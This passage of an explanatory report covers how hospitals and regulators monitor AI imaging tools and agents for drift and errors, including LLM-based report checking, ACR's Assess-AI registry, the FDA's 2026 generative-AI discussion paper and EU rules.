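Hospital staff who count a tool's alarms each month will notice a surge in false alarms but may not notice that the tool is missing more disease. Suppose a hospital takes 500 films a month and 25 of the patients have a disease. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises about 70 alarms. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the tool misses five more patients a month, but alarms fall only to about 65, which is well within normal monthly variation.

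Comparing each month's results with confirmed diagnoses would detect missed disease, but measured sensitivity varies widely when few patients have the disease. If a hospital had 25 such patients a month and the tool's true sensitivity stayed at 90%, measured sensitivity would fall below 85% by chance in about one month in four. A hospital that acted on every five-point drop would often investigate a tool that hadn't changed.

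*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a multi-agent system that uses a threshold like this. The system compares a classifier's latest results with its original test results and retrains the classifier if any measure has fallen by more than 5%. It retrained 8 of 18 classifiers. Six of these used image collections that the team had divided at random, so there was no change of date or scanner between the original and later images.

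Retraining greatly reduced the gaps in some cases. One measure of a classifier that looked for enlarged hearts had dropped by 40.6%, and retraining brought it back to within about 2% of the original result. That classifier's data set was the only one the team had divided by date, so it gives the most relevant evidence of drift. Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that the system needs true diagnoses, which hospitals often receive late or not at all.

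### Checking a brain-bleed tool against reports

Radiologists' reports arrive much sooner than confirmed diagnoses, and language models can read them in large numbers. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tried this at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia. They collected 29,766 head CTs taken at 14 hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025. A commercial triage tool from Viz.ai had checked each scan for bleeding inside the skull and flagged 1,469 (about 5%). Flanders and colleagues (2026) have since published the study in *npj Health Systems*.

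Nine language models read the "impression", the summary at the end of each report, and recorded whether it described a bleed. Eight ran on the hospital's own computers, and the ninth was a secure version of GPT-4o. Two radiologists checked 1,726 impressions, most of them from cases where the triage tool and the language models disagreed. They judged 236 impressions (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify and left them out.

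On the remaining 1,490, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did best overall, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72%. The smallest model did no better than chance. The models would probably do better on ordinary reports, since the cases in this sample were mostly disputed.

The team then scored the triage tool on all 29,766 scans, using different combinations of language models to decide which patients had a bleed. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

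| Who read the reports | Triage tool's score |
|---|---|
| All nine models, by majority | 0.571 |
| The three best models | 0.558 |
| The eight local models, when at least four agreed | 0.556 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.522 |

The triage tool's answers were the same each time, so a hospital that changed its report reader could mistake the resulting change in score for drift. Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one, but the table doesn't prove this. A higher score means only that the triage tool agreed more with that group's readings, which could still be wrong.

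A few errors in reading reports matter a great deal when a disease is uncommon. In the study, language models often mistook bruising on the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the triage tool correctly flags 45 of them. If the model reading the reports wrongly records a bleed in 10 of the other 950 patients, and the tool correctly flags none of them, the tool's measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%.

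The method also can't detect a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed. In this study, radiologists could see the tool's result while dictating, and their reliance on it could have made the tool look better than it was. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the tool flags 85. If radiologists confirm those 85 and find 14 of the other 15, the reports contain 99 bleeds and the tool's measured sensitivity is 86%. If they rely on the tool and find only 9 of the other 15, five more patients have an undetected bleed, but the tool's measured sensitivity rises to 90% because the reports contain only 94 bleeds.

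Flanders and colleagues did not record how many scans the triage tool failed to process. A hospital would need a separate count of scans sent and results received to notice such failures.

### ARCH-AI and Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology runs two programmes that put local testing and monitoring into practice. ARCH-AI, launched in 2024, recognises radiology departments that follow its recommendations. According to *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), a department attests that it has an oversight group, an inventory of its AI tools, local acceptance testing and continuing monitoring. The College deliberately leaves the details to each department. Recognition therefore shows patients that a department has declared that it has these processes, but it doesn't certify the accuracy of any particular tool.

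Assess-AI, a registry that ACR launched in November 2024, compares AI results with radiologists' reports (ACR, 2024). ACR's *Interest Form* lists participation as a requirement for ARCH-AI recognition. Hospitals submit the AI results, report text with identifying details removed, patient demographics and technical data about each scan. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that language models extract the findings from the reports, and the registry calculates how often these match the AI results. Listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging sites.

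The registry's reports are updated monthly, according to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*. Hospitals can compare their results with national figures and filter them by scanner and software version. Coombs and colleagues give the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers agreement between an AI tool and radiologists' reports. Filtering could link the drop to the upgraded scanners, and staff could then review the cases where the two disagree to look for the cause. The registry can help with the kind of problem that occurred in Grampian if enough cases come from each scanner. But like the Jefferson study, it relies on radiologists' reports, so it can miss errors that both radiologists and the tool make.

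ACR lists 12 uses that the registry supports, including brain bleeds, pneumothorax, blood clots in the lung and misplaced tubes. Each concerns a specific finding or measurement, so a hospital could use the registry to monitor some of an agent's tools. The hospital would still need its own records of which tools the agent called and how it combined their results.

Both programmes are expanding. ACR named the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland as the first ARCH-AI site outside the United States. In July 2026, ACR said it was working on a way for Assess-AI to assess models that draft whole reports and expected to add it soon. Such a model can influence the report that the registry uses to check it. If a radiologist signs a draft without noticing that it omits a fracture, comparing the draft with the signed report will show perfect agreement.

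## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper and the rules for approval

A manufacturer has to be allowed to supply a product before a hospital can test it on its own patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence a medical device needs before it goes on sale, and it has not settled what to require of imaging agents. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces content such as text. These include any imaging agent that counts as a device, because a language model writes the agent's answers.

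The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that the paper does not propose policy, specify what evidence manufacturers should submit, or address whether existing law would permit the approaches it discusses. The agency asked for comments by 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

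### What the FDA has authorised so far

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA determines that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This process suits a tool with one task, such as flagging brain bleeds on CT, but an agent that chooses among ten tools is harder to match to an existing device.

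Accounts differ on whether any authorised device uses generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. Both could be right if UpDoc's product was not yet on sale. The product is a poor precedent for an agent that picks its own imaging tools, because it relies on a fixed protocol. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications for clients, thinks the FDA could clear an agent in 2026 if its task is narrow and a clinician supervises it.

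According to Innolitics, the FDA wants to evaluate the final device as people will use it, not the underlying language model alone. The same reasoning applies to a classifier inside an agent, so clearance for each tool would not amount to clearance for the agent.

The tools might even reach hospitals with less review than they get now. Under a separate petition to the FDA, radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage would be exempt from premarket notification (the 510(k) process). ACR (2026) commented on the petition in February. If the FDA agreed to it, an agent's manufacturer could build on classifiers that no regulator had examined before sale.

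### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering a framework that places each function of a device on two axes, one for how independently the function acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis. The middle column of this table follows the FDA's examples, and the last column is inferred from them.

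| Position | Example | Imaging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information, non-directive | A risk score for future heart disease | Drafts measurements |
| Information, action-directing | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care | Recommends a follow-up scan |
| Action under professional supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees | Orders the follow-up scan for a doctor to confirm |
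| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Files a normal report that nobody reviews |

The second axis separates functions that act with similar independence. Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke carries more risk than prescribing antibiotics for a throat infection, because a mistake could kill the patient.

Crowell & Moring report that the FDA may place measurement functions higher on the harm axis because users often can't check them. A radiologist can remeasure a 12 mm nodule in seconds but can't easily redo a tumour volume outlined across hundreds of slices. The higher placement could therefore apply even to an agent that only drafts measurements, which looks like the safest of the three versions because it just gives the radiologist facts to use.

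A draft can also go beyond measurement and assign a diagnosis, which the FDA gives as an example of action-taking. An agent that measures a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.52 needs only a fixed cut-off to write "enlarged heart", which is arguably a diagnosis. If a radiologist signs the draft, it is unclear whether the diagnosis is the radiologist's own or a supervised action by the agent.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive by being specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "consider". An agent's advice that "CT in three months would be reasonable" could therefore count as action-directing. The risk would also depend on the reader. A chest radiologist may spot a wrong interval that a family doctor would follow, and the FDA asks whether use by generalists should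 count as raising the risk. The agency also treats errors in both directions as harmful, since a late scan can delay a cancer diagnosis and an early one can bring needless cost and worry.

An agent that files normal reports without review is at the autonomous end of the first axis. Its position on the second depends on what it might miss. A hospital could limit the agent to films taken before routine surgery, but missing a cancer on one of those films would still be a severe error, and no radiologist would be scheduled to look at the film again.

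Neither axis measures how often the output is wrong. In Grampian, Mia would have been at the same point on both axes before and after the machines' software upgrade, even though the upgrade roughly tripled its recall rate. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the framework with the usual method for device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As a function becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch its errors, so harm becomes more probable. A new scanner can also make harm more probable, even if oversight stays the same. The two axes can help determine how much testing an agent needs, but the testing has to show how the agent performs on different scanners.

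Covington points out that the framework also leaves open which functions count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, and how the regions correspond to the existing device classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Whether a function counts as a device is less doubtful for imaging agents than for health chatbots, because the FDA already authorises software that reads scans.

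### An exam, then practice

The FDA is considering a process, modelled on how doctors qualify, for gathering evidence about a device before it is sold. Nobody can test a device on every question when its inputs are open-ended, just as nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet. The device would first go through standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then through clinical confirmation in real or realistic conditions.

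Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a manufacturer would use the ones relevant to its device. The element for agents covers planning safely, recognizing tool errors, and including human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Roy and colleagues' audit and the faults in MedToolFault are early examples of tests for tool errors. Other elements cover knowing when to defer to a clinician, spotting implausible values, and giving consistent answers when the same case is run again or the question is reworded.

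The checkpoint requirement is awkward for the agent that files normal reports. A hospital can correct a report, but it may not be able to bring back a patient who was sent home because of it. If the FDA regarded filing as irreversible, a human would have to approve each report, and the agent would no longer be autonomous.

Changes of hospital and scanner get less explicit attention. The robustness tests that Innolitics describes cover repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and long conversations, and the tests across groups of people cover dialect and literacy. These tests matter most for a chatbot. WSGR, a law firm, describes the broader aim as checking that a device keeps its abilities across the conditions it is likely to meet in practice. A manufacturer of an imaging agent should take those conditions to include other makes of scanner, which a benchmark with reworded questions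 but only one source of images would not test.

The FDA also identifies problems with public benchmarks. A model may have seen the test cases in training, scores may have reached their ceiling, and the cases may not resemble ordinary patients. Prior exposure and unrepresentative cases are both concerns with ChestAgentBench, because its questions come from a public website of teaching cases. As one remedy, the FDA seeks comments on having qualified third parties keep test data hidden from manufacturers. A hidden collection of images from several scanners and hospitals could be used to test many imaging agents, and Innolitics notes that a shared test would give reviewers scores they could compare.

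Manufacturers would have to fix their methods and pass marks in advance and use graders independent of both the manufacturer and the language model's developer. The independence requirement would also apply to language models used as graders. Jin and colleagues' results support this, since the models they tested were most lenient towards their own mistakes. An independent grader can still be inaccurate, and Innolitics advises checking it against a sample that people have graded.

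Lenz argues that pass marks should be based on an earlier specification of what the device must do, and objects that the FDA's discussion paper gives no guidance on writing one for a device whose outputs vary. Whoever writes the specification for an imaging agent would have to decide whether a correct answer passes when one of the outlines used to reach it was wrong.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour: a test on past patients' data, shadow deployment (also called silent running), encounters with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgement of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. The next table is an inference about how the process might apply to the three agents, since the FDA has not assigned evidence to positions on the grid.

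| Version | Benchmarking that matters most | Suitable confirmation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts measurements | Accuracy, implausible values, repeated runs | Past scans that radiologists have measured | How far a measurement that is hard to check raises the risk |
| Recommends follow-up | Current guidelines, advice that is too urgent or not urgent enough | Shadow deployment, then clinicians' judgement of real cases | When wording becomes directive, and for which readers |
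| Files normal reports | Tool errors, calibration, deferral | A prospective study with long follow-up | How many misses are acceptable, and compared with whom |

The FDA asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes, and this is hardest for the last version. Suppose the FDA required 95% confidence that the agent misses serious disease in fewer than one filed report per 1,000. The manufacturer would need about 3,000 filed reports with trusted follow-up and no misses. A single miss would raise the number to about 4,700. These figures cover only one population and one mix of scanners.

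The choice of comparison group can also determine whether an agent passes. WSGR describes several candidates, including a panel of qualified clinicians, typical clinical performance, and the care patients would get without the device. Suppose an agent misses 8% of serious findings, a specialist misses 5%, and the junior doctor who reads films at night misses 12%. The agent is worse than the specialist but better than the care available at night. The FDA may also want to know how the radiologist and the agent perform together for the two versions that a radiologist supervises, while the version that files reports alone has to pass on its own performance.

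The FDA asks separately whether agents need extra evaluation because they take several steps, use external tools and give people fewer chances to intervene. According to Hall Render, the agency asks how chains of related actions should affect the pass marks. These chains matter even for the agent that drafts measurements. If it measures a nodule by choosing a slice, outlining the nodule and calculating the diameter, a radiologist who sees only "12 mm" has one chance to catch an error in any of the three steps.

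### Updates to the model, a tool or the scanner

An imaging agent can change without any decision by its manufacturer. The developer of its language model, or of a classifier it uses, may release a new version. A scanner upgrade can also change the agent's results.

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring after sale. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmark at set times and after events such as a change of underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. Manufacturers could also watch for drift caused by changes in patients, data or components. These methods would not detect the same changes in an imaging agent.

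| Change | Repeating the original benchmark | Clinicians reviewing a sample | Monitoring for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language model | Can detect it | Can detect frequent errors | May detect a shift in answers |
| New classifier | Can detect it if the whole agent is run | Can detect frequent errors | May detect a shift in alarms |
| New scanner software | Cannot detect it, because the test images predate the upgrade | Can detect frequent errors | Can detect it if results are separated by scanner |

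Testing an updated tool on its own isn't enough, because the agent's results can get worse even when the tool improves. In the earlier example, the agent corrected 30 of its classifier's 100 errors but added 20, leaving 90 wrong answers in 1,000 films. Suppose a new version of the classifier is wrong on only 80, but its errors are subtler and the agent's prompt was written for the old scores. If the agent now corrects 5 errors and adds 45, it is wrong on 120 films.

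Sampling works poorly for rare errors. If an agent files 10,000 normal reports a month and its misses rise from one per 1,000 to three, the number of patients with missed disease rises from 10 to 30. Clinicians who reviewed 200 of the reports would find no misses in more than half of such months. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software could do some of the monitoring, which would allow larger samples. That software would need its own evaluation, and it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

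The FDA has not decided which changes should need its approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The predetermined change control plan falls between these. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes in its application and can then make them without applying again.

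Such a plan would suit resetting a threshold after a scanner upgrade. The manufacturer could specify how many local cases it would use, how it would calculate the new threshold, and what sensitivity and specificity it would accept. A new language model is harder to plan for, because nobody knows beforehand how its behaviour will differ. Hall Render sees a tension between generative AI and plans that rely on specifying changes in advance.

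A manufacturer also has to find out when something changes. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could reveal updates to another company's model. Innolitics recommends contracts that require notice of updates and let the manufacturer stay on a fixed version. It has also proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. The manufacturer wouldn't learn about a scanner upgrade from either measure, and the hospital is better placed to report one.

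The FDA's proposed master files for foundation models would address part of this problem. A foundation model is a general model that other companies build on, such as the language model in an agent. The developer could confidentially give the FDA details of the model's design, training data, known failures and results for different patient groups, along with commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective.

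Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA raises the possibility that developers have little incentive to disclose. A file on the language model also wouldn't cover the agent's classifiers and segmenters. Knowing which scanners produced a segmenter's training images could matter as much as knowing how the language model was built.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The most contested idea the FDA considers in the paper is accepting more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards.

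Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a device in one population, costs a company money before it has any revenue, and can't reveal every failure. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the evidence from Grampian supports part of its case. Monthly recall rates there clearly showed the upgrade's effect on Mia, which a trial completed before the upgrade could not have done.

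The comparison does not account for patients being exposed to failures before monitoring finds them. Monitoring is also better at detecting false alarms than missed disease. Relying on it therefore looks more reasonable for an agent that drafts measurements, where a radiologist still reads every scan, than for one that files reports declaring scans normal. If the second agent missed disease, the error might come to light only when the patient returned with symptoms.

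Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. Its guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. She adds that the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers, while the ideas for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes.

FDA minutes from November 2024 record that Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted some generative AI devices to be presumed Class III or to face new and stricter approval routes. He also wanted strong monitoring after sale, so he was asking for more evidence both before and after approval. Public Citizen (2024) called for prompt removal of devices with newly recognised safety problems and for thresholds at which the FDA would suspend companies that repeatedly broke its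 rules. These demands matter to any proposal to accept less evidence before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, because monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results.

CTA, a technology trade association, asked for risk-based guidance specific to generative AI. It complained that the field had no standard way to prove that a tool was clinically valid and few established procedures for deciding who should monitor it.

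Hospitals also worry about who will do the monitoring. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association, responding to an earlier FDA request, asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. The 2026 paper does not settle how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should divide the work. Dividing it is harder for an imaging agent, because the manufacturer knows when the agent's prompt changes, the tool companies know when their models change, and the hospital knows when its scanners change.

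Radiologists have been involved since November 2024, when leaders of ACR's data science institute presented at the FDA advisory committee's meeting on generative AI. After the discussion paper came out, ACR announced that its experts were preparing a response and invited members to contribute.

### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the European Union, an AI medical device can fall under both the medical device regulation and the AI Act. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the first as the more specific law, concerned with clinical safety and performance. The AI Act is broader and adds requirements on matters such as bias and transparency.

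Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* describes the main way a device becomes high-risk under the AI Act. The device must need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, and the AI must be either a safety component or the product itself, as software sold as a medical device can be. The notified body then has to certify the AI system as well as the device. The article predates the EU's 2026 Omnibus amendments, so manufacturers can't rely on it for the dates when the duties apply.

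The European test depends less on how independently the agent acts than the FDA's grid does. If all three versions of the imaging agent were sold as medical software and needed assessment by a notified body, all would be high-risk, including the one that only drafts measurements. The FDA's approach would distinguish between them more finely, but it is still a set of questions, while the European duties are law.
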